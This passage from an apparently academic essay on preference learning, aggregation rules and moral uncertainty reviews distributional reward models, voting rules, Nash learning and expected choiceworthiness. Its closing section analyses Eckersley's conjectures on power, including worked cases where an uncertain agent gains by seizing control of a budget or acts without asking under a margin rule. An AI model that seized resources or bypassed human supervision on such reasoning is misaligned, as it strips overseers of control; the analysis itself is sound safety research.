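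Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda ranking matches average utility if hidden context adds an independent random amount to each option's utility, drawn from the same well-behaved distribution every time. The Pell Grant example violates this condition because people's circumstances change the value of one option far more than the others. In general, the Borda score replaces each person's utility for an option with its percentile among all the options, which shrinks very strong likes and dislikes. *The Sign Estimator* similarly finds that the standard approach can give too much influence to weak preferences and too little to strong ones. Shrinking strong preferences is not always bad, since a system that follows whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

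Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each option a probability distribution over utilities instead of a single score. One version learns a mean and a variance for each option, and another learns probabilities for a set of evenly spaced utilities. Both fit the data by comparing independent draws, as the ordinal rating model does.

The first test of the distributional method used artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility equalled its number. From 0.8 upwards, a hidden coin toss made the utility either twice the number or zero, so the average utility still equalled the number. The option at 1 therefore had the highest average utility, but it won only 55% of its comparisons, while an option just below 0.8 won 90%. Standard training followed the Borda scores, as the theorem predicts. The distributional method gave the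 options above 0.8 wide distributions, correctly identifying them as the ones affected by hidden context.

The main experiment used HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. A model trained on both halves gets no information about which instruction applied. The researchers tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get harmful answers from a chatbot, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. They also measured how often, on ordinary requests, each model picked the answer that people had found more helpful. The "risk-averse" versions scored each answer by the 1st percentile of its distribution.

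| Model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | helpful half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | harmless half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, risk-averse | both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Evenly spaced utilities | both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Evenly spaced utilities, risk-averse | both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

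The distributions alone made the models slightly worse on jailbreaks, and the improvement came entirely from penalising answers with wide distributions. The method also detected the mixture of instructions. With means and variances, the text of the answers explained 0.89 of the variation in utility for the helpful half, 0.77 for the harmless half and 0.53 for both together. With evenly spaced utilities, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. A score of 0.53 thus indicated mixed instructions in the first version and a single instruction in the second, so a designer would need another dataset for comparison to interpret it.

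The method deliberately leaves out uncertainty that comes from having little data, so the distributions would stay wide however many people answered. A wide distribution therefore does not indicate low credence. The method also counts both differences in values and simple mistakes as hidden context, though a designer would want to treat them very differently.

### What anonymous answers cannot show

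Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that this difficulty comes from the data, not from any particular model. They consider the usual procedure, in which each person must pick a winner and nobody records who answered, and they assume that people with no preference toss a fair coin. Each of the four populations below would then give dialysis 70% of the votes.

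| Population | Same person changes her answer when asked again | Two people disagree | Abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers, choosing dialysis 70% of the time | 42% | 42% | 0% |
| 70% always prefer dialysis, 30% always prefer hip replacements | 0% | 42% | 0% |
| 40% always prefer dialysis, 60% have no preference | 30% | 42% | 60% |
| 40% always prefer dialysis, 60% waver evenly | 30% | 42% | 0% |

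Even an unlimited number of anonymous votes is not enough to tell these populations apart. A share of 0.7 can occur when anywhere from 0% to 60% of responses express no preference. If two of these populations call for different actions, any test based only on such votes has at least a 50% chance of being wrong for one of them.

Two changes to the survey fix this. Asking the same people twice measures lasting disagreement, because the gap between the last two kinds of inconsistency (42% minus 30%, for example) is exactly half the variance in people's average answers. Letting people abstain measures how many have no preference. A designer needs both changes because, as the table shows, repeating questions does not by itself separate the last two populations, and allowing abstentions does not by itself separate the first, second and fourth.

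Saravanan and colleagues tested this on artificial data with three kinds of disagreement, which called for averaging out the noise, personalising the system, or asking for more information. They matched the vote shares across the three cases. A rule that used only anonymous votes did little better than guessing, and only a rule that used both repeats and abstentions reliably identified all three. The paper has no human data, and its "no preference" category still mixes ties, refusals and dilemmas.

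A related problem is finding out which types of people are in a population. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) studies this for direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), the paper shows that pairwise choices do not identify the distribution of preferences among annotators, and that identifying it requires rankings of three or more answers. For example, people spread evenly over all six rankings of A, B and C give the same pairwise shares as people split evenly between A-B-C and C-B-A, but full rankings would distinguish the two groups.

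Another approach is to track who gave each answer. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) argues that a single system for a mixed population should maximise the average reward across types of user, and shows that learning to do so requires information about the annotators. It also proves that methods which minimise an average loss over anonymous comparisons, as most practical methods do, cannot consistently estimate how much reward differences vary from person to person. Two answers from each person are enough to estimate this variation and provide a first correction to the trained system.

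According to *MixDPO* (2026), about 115 people annotated the widely used HH-RLHF dataset, but the public version does not show who made each comparison. Two more recent datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, draw on a broader pool of annotators and include information about them.

These methods can separate lasting disagreement from passing noise, but neither is a degree of belief about which outcome is better. A 70% share of votes supports near-certainty if everyone wavers independently around a correct answer. But if 70% of people always disagree with the other 30%, we need to know why before we can infer much from the votes.

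### Wavering and cycles in one person's choices

A person who gives different answers on different days may have a sensible ranking each time. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, describe an adviser who meets a student at an alumni centre, a library or a coffee shop, and always picks the place nearest to where she has been teaching. She teaches in a different building on each of three days of the week, so the day is a hidden context that determines her ranking. Over a term, she chooses the alumni centre over the library two thirds of the time, and does the same for the library over the coffee shop and the coffee shop over the alumni centre. Her choices over the term form Condorcet's cycle, although her ranking on any given day has no cycle.

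Psychologists have tried to find out whether people's inconsistent choices are like hers, or whether some people actually have circular preferences. Amos Tversky ran the best-known experiment in 1969. He used five gambles in which larger prizes came with smaller chances of winning. He offered each of the ten pairs 20 times, with other choices in between so that people would not remember their answers. He selected eight participants from 18 volunteers because they had seemed prone to cycles in a preliminary session. He treated a person as preferring whichever gamble in a pair they chose more than half the time. He found cycles in these majorities and concluded that people's preferences could be intransitive.

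The adviser would fail Tversky's test too. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore reanalysed his data with the triangle inequality, which is a complete test of coherence for five options. Six of the eight people violated it, but only one by more than chance could easily explain. Among 107 datasets that pooled answers from many people, 12 violated it, four of them significantly.

They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student chose 20 times between every pair of gambles in three sets of five: Tversky's gambles with prizes updated to between $22.40 and $28.00, a second set with equal average winnings, and a third with prizes such as books and coffee. Two of the 54 datasets, both from the same student, violated the triangle inequality significantly. Chance alone would produce two or three at the usual 5% threshold. The test was reasonably sensitive, since it rejected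 77% of datasets simulated from randomly chosen incoherent probabilities.

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agrees that the evidence for intransitivity is weak but objects to the test because choice shares do not record which answers a person gave together. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A in 66 of 100 rounds, and the exact reverse in the other 34, is intransitive in every round. Her circular sum is 3 × 0.66 = 1.98, which is below the limit of 2, so she still passes the test.

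The test also assumes that a person's successive choices are independent. Birnbaum found in the students' data that 15 of the 18 answered more similarly in rounds close together than in rounds far apart. He prefers a model in which people keep a fixed set of preferences within a round and make independent mistakes. If someone answers the same question twice in a round and errs each time with probability e, she switches with probability 2e(1 − e), so we can estimate e from how often she switches.

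In an earlier experiment by Birnbaum, 327 people chose twice between the same two gambles. Of these, 181 chose the safer gamble both times, 75 chose the riskier one both times and 71 switched. The model estimates that the error rate was 12% and that 72% of people truly preferred the safer gamble, although only 66% of choices were for it. The model fitted the data for all ten pairs of gambles, while the assumption of independent choices failed badly for every pair. Birnbaum also reports that only about 1% of people had truly intransitive preferences over one set of three gambles.

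Mistakes can also make a transitive person fail the triangle test. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) gives the example of someone who always prefers x to y and y to z, but errs 5% of the time on each of those pairs and mistakenly chooses z over x 25% of the time. The circular sum is 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.25 = 2.15, above the limit of 2.

They use response times to get round the problem. People decide more slowly, and make more mistakes, when two options are close in value. Suppose that, whatever time limit we set, a person has chosen x within the limit at least as often as y. If response time depends only on the strength of her preference at that moment, her average strength of preference must favour x or be zero. If her preferences come from utilities, these average differences must sum to zero round any circle of options, because each option's utility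 is added once and subtracted once. They therefore can't all favour the next option in the circle, even if her utilities change from day to day. If response times show that they do, that is evidence of genuinely intransitive preferences.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues apply this to two existing datasets of repeated gambles and conclude that a substantial proportion of the violations are genuine. They illustrate the idea with a rough count of intransitive cycles in people's majority choices. In one dataset, people averaged 19.5 of 95 possible cycles, and in 54% of those cycles every decision was faster than the person's median. In the other, the figures were 47.2 of 306 cycles and 90%. The rough count is weaker evidence than the formal test, because someone like the adviser could answer quickly every day and still produce a cycle. The formal test depends on the link between speed and strength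 of preference, which familiarity or a habit of answering quickly could disturb.

The most common cycles resemble spectrum arguments. People repeatedly accept a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance of winning, then accept a much worse chance for a much larger prize, which returns them to the gamble they started with. A coherent Z would have to misrepresent some of these people's choices. But gambles for small prizes are weak evidence of how often supervisors would rank populations in a circle, as Eckersley expects them to.

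### From answers to credences

A designer who wants credences could estimate how accurate each annotator is and weight the votes accordingly. The statisticians Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979. It alternates between estimating each item's correct label from the annotators' accuracy and estimating their accuracy from those labels. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) uses this method to combine labels from two language models.

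We can measure judges' accuracy without knowing any answers by looking at how often they agree. Suppose three judges make independent errors and any two of them agree on 58% of questions. Two judges who are each right with probability q agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 0.58 when q is either 0.7 or 0.3, so the judges may be usually right or usually wrong. The GitHub study settles this by starting from 400 labels made by people and assuming that annotators are more often right than wrong. Nobody has 400 moral comparisons with agreed answers, so a designer would have to rely on the assumption alone.

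The assumption of independent errors is just as important. Three judges who know nothing might all follow the same misleading impression on 16% of questions, where it is right only half the time, and toss coins on the rest. Any two of them would agree 58% of the time, as would any two judges with independent errors and an accuracy of 0.7. With only three judges, we cannot tell the two groups apart from their answers.

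*Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* (2016) adapts the method to comparisons by assuming that each pair has one true preference, which each annotator reverses with her own probability. *RE-PO* (2025) estimated the reliability of 227 annotators in the MultiPref dataset and gave some of them clearly lower reliability, even when its starting estimates averaged 0.95 or 0.99. RE-PO lowers an annotator's reliability when her answers conflict with the preferences the model has learned, so an annotator who consistently cares more about pain than others do may look the same as a careless one.

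Repeated questions help distinguish careless people from people with unusual values, because only the careless ones contradict themselves. But there may be no clear group of bad annotators to remove. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each person's answers varied within a theme in the PluriHarms dataset, compared with random answering. Most people were more consistent than chance, and inconsistency varied smoothly across the group.

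Even when there is one right answer and errors are purely random, predicting what people will say is easier than learning what is true. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (2024) measures success by agreement with the true utility function, not with people's noisy answers. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik prove there that under common models of noise, including Bradley–Terry, the number of comparisons needed can grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. The difficulty comes from near-ties. If people choose the better option only 50.5% of the time, it takes about 38,000 answers to be reasonably sure which one they favour. The problem is much easier when the learner can choose which pairs to ask about.

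Another approach is to ask judges how confident they are. Their answers are at least probabilities that one option is better, and they distinguish 70% sure from 99% sure, which a forced choice does not. Combining the answers is harder, because the right method depends on whether the judges share evidence. If ten judges all say 0.7 after reading the same report, a credence of 0.7 is reasonable. If they each have independent evidence and started from even odds, the combined odds are (7/3)¹⁰, or almost 4,800 to 1. Averaging gives 0.7 in both cases, which is far too low in the second.

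Deliberation fits Eckersley's definition, since his evidence k includes philosophical arguments. A judge who has never heard Huemer's defence of the Repugnant Conclusion is missing part of k. Discussion can also reveal whether people disagree about facts, misunderstand the question or have different values. But it makes their votes less independent. Suppose ten judges, each with an accuracy of 0.7, vote 7–3, talk, and then vote 9–1. The formula for independent judges would raise the odds that the majority is right from 30 to 1 to almost 900 to 1, although the two who changed their minds may only have followed the majority. A designer could reduce this problem by collecting private answers and reasons both before and after the discussion.

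### Calibration without known answers

Whichever method a designer chooses, the resulting credences should be calibrated. Weather forecasters can check their calibration by counting how often it rains after they give a 70% chance. For moral comparisons, designers usually have only more human choices to check against, and these test how well a model predicts choices rather than whether its credences are calibrated. Suppose people split 70–30 on each of 1,000 pairs. A model that gives the majority's choice 0.7 each time predicts the split perfectly. But with the same survey results, the majority could be right about 950 of the pairs, in which case the average credence in its choice should have been 0.95, or about 600, in which case it should have been 0.6.

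Questions with known answers can partly substitute for moral questions when measuring judges' accuracy. A designer can ask judges which of two treatments extended patients' lives more, check their answers against hospital records, and assume they are equally accurate on moral comparisons. This works only if accuracy on the factual questions predicts accuracy on the moral ones, and someone who predicts survival well may be no better than others at judging whether a longer life is worth more pain.

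Conflicting principles make it possible to test a system's confidence without knowing which rankings are correct. At most three of the four rankings in Arrhenius's circle of worlds (75%) can be correct, so a system that gives each a credence of 0.9 is overconfident by at least 15 percentage points on average. Running the test on many such circles would detect a system that is confident in too many incompatible claims, but not one that has every comparison backwards, because reversing a correct ordering creates no cycle.

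## Choosing an action from pairwise probabilities

A hospital system with a credence of 0.7 that dialysis is better than hip replacements still has to decide what to fund. A system with a partial ordering is worse off, because the ordering gives it no basis for choosing between two unranked options. Eckersley calls this the largest difficulty with partial orderings. Such a system could do nothing, ask for supervision, choose at random, search for a clearly better action, treat the unranked options as equal, or do research to break the tie. He thinks none of these is ideal. Probabilities allow more precise rules, and he suggests two.

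### Eckersley's two rules

Under the random-draw rule, the agent discards every action that isn't sufficiently likely to be best. It then picks one of the others at random, giving a higher chance to those more likely to be best. Under the margin rule, the agent takes the action most likely to be best if its probability exceeds the runner-up's by at least a margin δ, and otherwise asks for supervision.

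In the hospital example, dialysis (A), hip replacements (B) and vaccination (C) are best with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.25, the random-draw rule discards vaccination, then funds dialysis with probability 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%, and hip replacements with probability 37.5%. Dialysis leads hip replacements by 0.2, so under the margin rule the system funds dialysis if δ is 0.1 and asks for supervision if δ is 0.3.

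The threshold is there because some actions are too dangerous to try as experiments, and the randomness prevents the same principle from losing every time.

Both rules need each outcome's probability of being best. Z usually doesn't determine this probability, but it does set an upper limit. An outcome can't be best more often than it beats any one rival, so its probability of being best is at most its lowest entry in the table. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, use this limit to test whether people's choices could come from preferences that change but are always transitive. In the hospital table, each outcome's probability of being best equals this limit.

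Pairwise probabilities also give a lower limit on the probability that an option is best. If dialysis is better than hip replacements with probability 0.95 and better than vaccination with probability 0.9, the remaining probabilities, 0.05 and 0.1, add up to 0.15, so dialysis is best with probability at least 0.85. Its probability of being best then exceeds the runner-up's by at least 0.7, so a designer who has only Z can safely apply the margin rule with any δ up to 0.7. This works less well with many options. If an option is better than each of fifty rivals with probability 0.98, the lower limit is zero.

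A more awkward problem is that an option's probability of being best depends on how the options are listed. Suppose two suppliers offer the dialysis programme and each is equally likely to be very slightly better, so each version has a 0.25 chance of being best. Hip replacements still have 0.3, so they become the option most likely to be best, although nothing about the programmes has changed. A language model can write millions of slightly different answers to the same question, and probably none of them would pass a threshold. The designer could group similar options, but would then have to decide what counts as similar.

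Asking for supervision helps only if the supervisor knows something the system doesn't. In the cases that worried Eckersley most, the supervisors are also torn, so the margin rule needs a default for when they can't answer.

### Rules that use only Z

Voting theorists have designed many rules that use only pairwise numbers. The simplest picks the majority winner, if one exists, which is an outcome with a probability above 0.5 of being the better one in each pairwise comparison with another outcome. The Borda rule picks the outcome with the highest Borda score.

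A maximal lottery assigns each outcome a probability, and the system draws an outcome using those probabilities. They are chosen so that the drawn outcome is at least as likely to be better than any given outcome as to be worse. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that such a lottery is the best strategy in a game where two players each name an outcome without seeing the other's choice, and the player who named the better one wins. A theorem by John von Neumann guarantees that at least one such lottery exists.

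In the hospital table, A beats B with probability 0.7 but only ties with C, so there is no majority winner. A is still the only outcome that doesn't lose to any other. The Borda rule also ranks A first, with scores of 0.6 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.35 for C. Choosing A for certain is a maximal lottery, but because of the tie, so is any mixture of A and C that gives A at least 60%. Against B, A has a margin of 0.4 (0.7 minus 0.3) and C has a deficit of 0.6 (0.8 minus 0.2), which cancel when A has 60% and C has 40%.

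Moving one percentage point of credence from A-B-C to C-A-B turns the majorities into a cycle. A now beats B with probability 0.70, B beats C with 0.79, and C beats A with 0.51.

| Probabilities of A-B-C, B-C-A, C-A-B | Majority winner | Borda rule | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51, 0.30, 0.19 | A | A | A for certain |
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | none (A and C tie) | A | A at least 60%, C the rest |
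| 0.49, 0.30, 0.21 | none (cycle) | A | A 58%, B 2%, C 40% |
| 1/3 each | none (cycle) | three-way tie | 1/3 each |

When three outcomes form a cycle, each one's chance in the lottery is proportional to the margin between the other two. In the third row, A's chance comes from B's margin over C (0.58), B's from C's margin over A (0.02), and C's from A's margin over B (0.40).

C therefore gets 40%, although it is the least likely to be best and has the lowest Borda score. It gets this much because it is the only outcome that beats A, though the margin is small. If the system chose A, its choice would be better than C with probability 0.49, and the lottery raises this worst case only to 0.50. In an election, that difference may be worth having, because a majority of voters could otherwise complain that they preferred another candidate. The same reason does not seem to justify a hospital funding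 vaccination 40% of the time when it is unsure which programme is better.

The lottery is also unstable. Between the first row and the third, a shift of two percentage points raises C's chance from zero to 40%. *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2021) cites the partial defence that a small change in the table can change the lottery a great deal but hardly affects how well it does against other outcomes. That is true here, since choosing A for certain falls short by only 0.01.

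If a designer ignored the cycle and compared outcomes two at a time, always keeping the winner, the result would depend on the order of comparison. Starting with A against B leads to C, starting with B against C leads to A, and starting with C against A leads to B.

The Borda rule avoids this problem but, like the probability of being best, is sensitive to duplicates. If the hospital lists vaccination twice, A's average falls to (0.7 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 0.57 and B's rises to (0.3 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3 = 0.63, so B wins. Under a maximal lottery, an exact copy only divides the copied option's share. Halpern and colleagues point out, however, that adding an almost identical option can change the lottery in other ways.

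Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object to both rules as unfair. If slightly more than half of a population prefers one of two options, the Borda rule and the maximal lottery both choose that option every time. Random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and follows her first choice, gives each option a chance equal to its share of first choices. Eckersley's random-draw rule without a threshold does the same with credences. Kim and colleagues show that no method can implement random dictatorship from pairwise shares alone, because these don't determine people's first choices. So they work out which first-choice shares are compatible with the table, and guarantee each option a chance of at least some fraction of its true share.

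### Language models trained with these rules

Ordinary training on comparisons pushes a language model towards the answer with the highest Borda score. Nash learning from human feedback instead pushes it towards the maximal lottery, a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats more than half the time. During training, a preference model compares the language model's answers with those of another model, often an earlier version of the same model, and estimates which answer people would prefer.

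Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) tested the difference in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* by training Gemma 2 2B, a small model, to name a favourite colour. They generated 2,048 comparisons from an artificial population. When the population's preferences formed Condorcet's cycle, ordinary training produced a model that always answered green, an arbitrary result of the training run. The version trained towards a maximal lottery named each colour about a third of the time.

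In another test, 60% of the population ranked the colours blue, red, green, and the rest ranked them red, green, blue. Ordinary training settled on red, the Borda winner, while the other method settled on blue, which most people preferred to each alternative. When the researchers removed green from the options, ordinary training switched to blue, although nobody's preference between red and blue had changed. These tests confirm that the training does what the theory predicts, but they used only three one-word answers, so they don't show whether this behaviour matters for real conversations.

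The gains reported in larger experiments are harder to interpret. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) re-implemented Direct Nash Optimization in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*. In each of three rounds, the model wrote several answers to each request, and GPT-4o scored them alongside an answer of its own. The model then learned from pairs of answers whose scores were far apart. Its win rate against GPT-4o, adjusted for answer length, rose from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B.

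The improvement may not have come from aiming at a maximal lottery. The theory uses each answer's probability of beating the model's other answers, but the practical version replaces this with a single score. Scores can't form a cycle, so the comparisons for any one request contained none. Leaving out GPT-4o's own answers lowered performance by 6 to 10 percentage points, as did two other changes to the procedure. GPT-4o was also the judge in the final test, and judges tend to favour models trained on their own output. Tsai and colleagues report only single runs, and they state that the theory's guarantees don't apply to the practical procedure.

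In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that simple versions of Nash learning explore too few different answers. They add a term that encourages exploration and report better results than earlier methods on several benchmarks with Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

Some cycles arise because a judge combines several criteria into one verdict. *Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that language models acting as judges often have cyclic preferences, and that asking them about each criterion separately reduces the cycles but doesn't eliminate them. Their method, PROSPER, trains a model to do well against similar models on whichever criterion it is currently worst at. In instruction following and general conversation, PROSPER outperformed all the methods they compared it with.

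Separate criteria can also reveal compromises that a single verdict misses. In an illustration by Bhatia and colleagues, 60% of people prefer a comfortable self-driving policy to a fast one, but a majority prefers an even mixture of the two to either. A maximal lottery computed from the overall verdicts can't account for this, because the calculation treats a mixture's chance of winning as the average of its parts' chances. Similarly, the hospital could split its budget between dialysis and hip replacements. That split is a fourth outcome that needs its own comparisons, and it is not equivalent to tossing a coin between the two programmes.

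*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) gives conditions under which this kind of training always finds a majority winner if there is one. It also proves that when the game's payoff is a smooth function of people's preferences, the training can't make a model's answers match the distribution of those preferences exactly. A designer who wants that kind of match, as Kim and colleagues do, needs a different method.

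### How much better one outcome is

The main objection to acting on Z is that it contains no information about the size of the difference between two outcomes. Suppose each possible ordering of the hospital's options comes with values on a common scale.

| Correct ordering | Probability | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-C | 0.5 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| B-C-A | 0.3 | −100 | 10 | 9 |
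| C-A-B | 0.2 | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| Expected value | | −23.2 | 9.1 | 4.7 |

A is better than B with probability 0.7, has the highest Borda score and is the most likely to be best. But its expected value is far below B's, because A would be disastrous if the ordering B-C-A were correct. B is never more than 2 points below the best option, while A could be 110 points below it.

If the −100 is changed to 8, all three orderings and every entry of Z stay the same, but A's expected value rises to 9.2, slightly above B's 9.1. The two cases require opposite choices, so no rule that uses only Z can be right in both. The full distribution over orderings is also the same in both cases, so knowing it wouldn't help. Eckersley's own rules therefore face the same objection.

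Asking for supervision doesn't solve the problem, because under the margin rule the system asks when the probabilities are close, regardless of the stakes. With δ at 0.1, it would fund dialysis without asking even if the value in the second row were minus a million. It would ask about two options with equal chances of being best even if they differed in value by a hundredth of a point. A designer with any information about stakes could use it to decide when the system should ask.

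Even when everyone knows the values and can measure them in money, choosing the probable winner can produce a cycle. Butler and Pogrebna describe three independent investments, each worth $3 million on average. The first pays $4 million with probability 2/3 and otherwise $1 million. The second always pays $3 million. The third pays $5 million with probability 1/3 and otherwise $2 million. The first beats the second with probability 2/3, the second beats the third with probability 2/3, and the third beats the first with probability 5/9. The cycle arises because this rule ignores the size of each win.

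They defend this way of choosing in one setting, where a fund manager will give a bonus to whoever picks the best-performing investment, so only winning matters. Decisions about hospital budgets and future populations are not contests of this kind.

A system that ignores how strongly people prefer one option to another can lose average utility. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility a trained system delivers. Distortion depends on a number β, which is higher the more reliably each person picks the option she values more. When β is large, the distortion of Nash learning is about β/2, and no method that uses the same comparisons can guarantee less. The distortion of ordinary training is at least about β, and it can be exponentially large in β,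 or unlimited, when training must also keep the model close to its original behaviour.

If β is 20, Nash learning could therefore deliver as little as a tenth of the achievable average. More reliable choices make the problem worse because people err more often when options are close in value, so their mistakes carry information about intensity that perfectly reliable choices lack. According to Halpern and colleagues, the result also assumes that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, which excludes a value like −100 among values of 10.

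### Voting and expected value under moral uncertainty

The objection assumes that values in different rows of the table can be meaningfully compared. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty have long argued about whether they can. The best-known rule in that field is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which means multiplying each theory's value for an option by the credence in that theory, adding up the results, and choosing the option with the highest total.

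In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins (2025) describes a lottery winner who could give her money to a malaria charity or to her family. The gifts to the charity and to her family are worth 1,000 and 10 under an impartial theory, and 40 and 60 under a theory of family obligations. Her credence is 0.4 in the impartial theory and 0.6 in the other. The charity then has an expected value of 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 40 = 424, against 40 for her family, so under the rule she should choose the charity even though she thinks the theory of family obligations is more likely to be true.

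Makins explains why the calculation may be meaningless. Multiplying all of a theory's values by 100 changes neither its ranking nor the relative sizes of the gaps between options. If we do this to the theory of family obligations, the charity scores 2,800 and the family 3,604, and the recommendation reverses. Neither theory determines which scale is right. Some moral views, such as the Ten Commandments, neither assign numbers to acts nor rank them.

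The best reason to use Z is that voting methods don't need a common scale. As Makins notes, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord propose tools from decision theory and social choice for theories that lack the structure expected choiceworthiness requires. If a designer has only a credence for each possible ranking, the −100 in the hospital table doesn't exist, so ignoring it isn't a flaw in a rule.

But this reply doesn't justify discarding all information about size. Even if two theories have no common scale, one gap within a theory can be much larger than another. In the second row of the hospital table, B and C are almost equal and A is far below both, whatever the units. We can keep this information by rescaling each row so that its worst option gets 0 and its best gets 1. The expected scores are then 0.60 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.50 for C, so B wins even though each theory has the same range. A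 system that stores only Z can't do this calculation. A weakness of rescaling is that adding an option shrinks the gaps between the others in any theory that places it far below them.

A common scale would bring back another problem, known as swamping or fanaticism. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, call an outcome fanatical if a theory with low credence has an outsized effect on it. Suppose the system has a credence of 0.001 in a theory that values dialysis at minus a million. That takes 1,000 points off dialysis's expected value, which is more than everything else in the table put together. As Makins says, this sensitivity to unlikely but serious outcomes is also what makes the rule attractive, since it gives us a reason to wear a seatbelt when a crash is unlikely. Voting rules limit the effect. A theory with a credence of 0.001 can change a Borda score by at most 0.001,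 however extreme the values it assigns. But this also limits the effect of a low-credence warning that happens to be correct.

Makins proposes to avoid these problems by asking how much the person choosing would want each option if a given theory were true. All the values are then hers, so they share a scale, and she can care less about a theory's claims than the theory requires. This approach is harder to apply to software that makes decisions for the public, because someone must decide whose desires to count.

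Expected choiceworthiness can also go wrong if a system trusts a theory more for some actions than for others. Szabo and Modgil describe a firefighting robot that must choose between saving a patient and saving a store of insulin. Its forecast of how many lives the insulin will save is unreliable, so the robot gives the utilitarian theory less weight for that action. They prove that a system with such weights can rank one action above another even when every theory ranks them the other way. Suppose theory 1 values two actions at 2 and 1, and theory 2 values them at 10 and 9. If the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 for the first action but 0.1 and 0.9 for the second, the first scores 2.8 and the second 8.2. Szabo and Modgil compare this reversal to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend found in every group reverses when the groups are combined. They do not think it is necessarily a defect.

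Côté (2023) is more pessimistic, arguing in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness* that expected choiceworthiness is undefined on minimal assumptions about what a moral theory is, and that any theory of how to decide under moral uncertainty produces pathological results. His conclusion also applies to voting rules, so it gives a designer no reason to prefer them.

The choice of rule is therefore a moral decision. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that combining people's judgements only moves moral questions elsewhere, often where they are harder to see. In the hospital example, two designers can have the same credences about which ranking is correct, yet the one who picks the Borda rule funds dialysis and the one who maximises expected value on the original table funds hip replacements.

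### Two conjectures about power

Eckersley hoped that uncertain objectives would also make powerful AI systems less dangerous. He was responding to the idea of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different goals adopt some of the same sub-goals, including taking power away from others. Someone is likely to act against almost any specific objective, so an agent pursuing it may have reason to disempower them. His totalitarian convergence conjecture is that powerful agents with open-ended objectives held with certainty will disempower others in all or almost all cases. His pluralistic non-convergence conjecture is that powerful agents with uncertain objectives will not disempower others unless those others probably threaten a wide range of objectives.

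Eckersley argues that an agent with doubts about the right thing to do is more likely to tolerate people who pursue something else, because they may be right. He sees the same pattern in politics, where totalitarian movements have often rested on claims of moral certainty. His claim about "almost all" objectives excludes those carefully designed to preserve other agents, though he is unsure whether anyone could define one. He also discusses Nick Bostrom's argument that even a limited goal, such as making exactly one million paperclips, could lead an agent to grab resources to keep checking its count. Eckersley thinks designers could probably prevent this by rounding off the estimated probability of success or adding a small penalty for extra actions.

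The non-convergence conjecture faces a difficulty because money, computing power and control are useful for many different goals. An agent may be uncertain whether its objective is to make paperclips or staples, but it is better off owning the steelworks in either case. If taking over the steelworks is better on every objective the agent considers possible, Z gives that action a probability of 1.

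Uncertainty can even add a reason to seek control. In the original hospital table, the best immediate choice is B, with an expected value of 9.1. If the system could hold on to the budget until it learned which ordering was correct, it would get 10 in every case, so control of the budget is worth up to 0.9. A system already certain of A-B-C would gain nothing by waiting, because it could fund dialysis at once and get 10.

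People could get the same 0.9 by keeping control of the budget and telling the system what they learn. This is the most promising part of Eckersley's idea, because an agent that depends on people for information about its objective has a reason not to silence them. That reason lasts only while people know something the agent can't find out another way, so it would disappear if the agent could learn as much from records of past decisions or stopped being uncertain.

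What the agent is uncertain about therefore matters more than how uncertain it is. Human doubters are tolerant partly because they suspect that other people's aims, or their freedom to pursue them, have value. An agent would need some credence in objectives that include this value, and a decision rule that gives those objectives enough weight. Suppose it has a credence of 0.7 in objectives on which seizing control is better by 1 point, and 0.3 in objectives on which it is worse by 100. The expected gain is 0.7 − 30 = −29.3, so an agent that maximises expected value leaves people alone. Under the margin rule, seizing control leads by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the agent goes ahead without asking unless δ is higher than 0.4.

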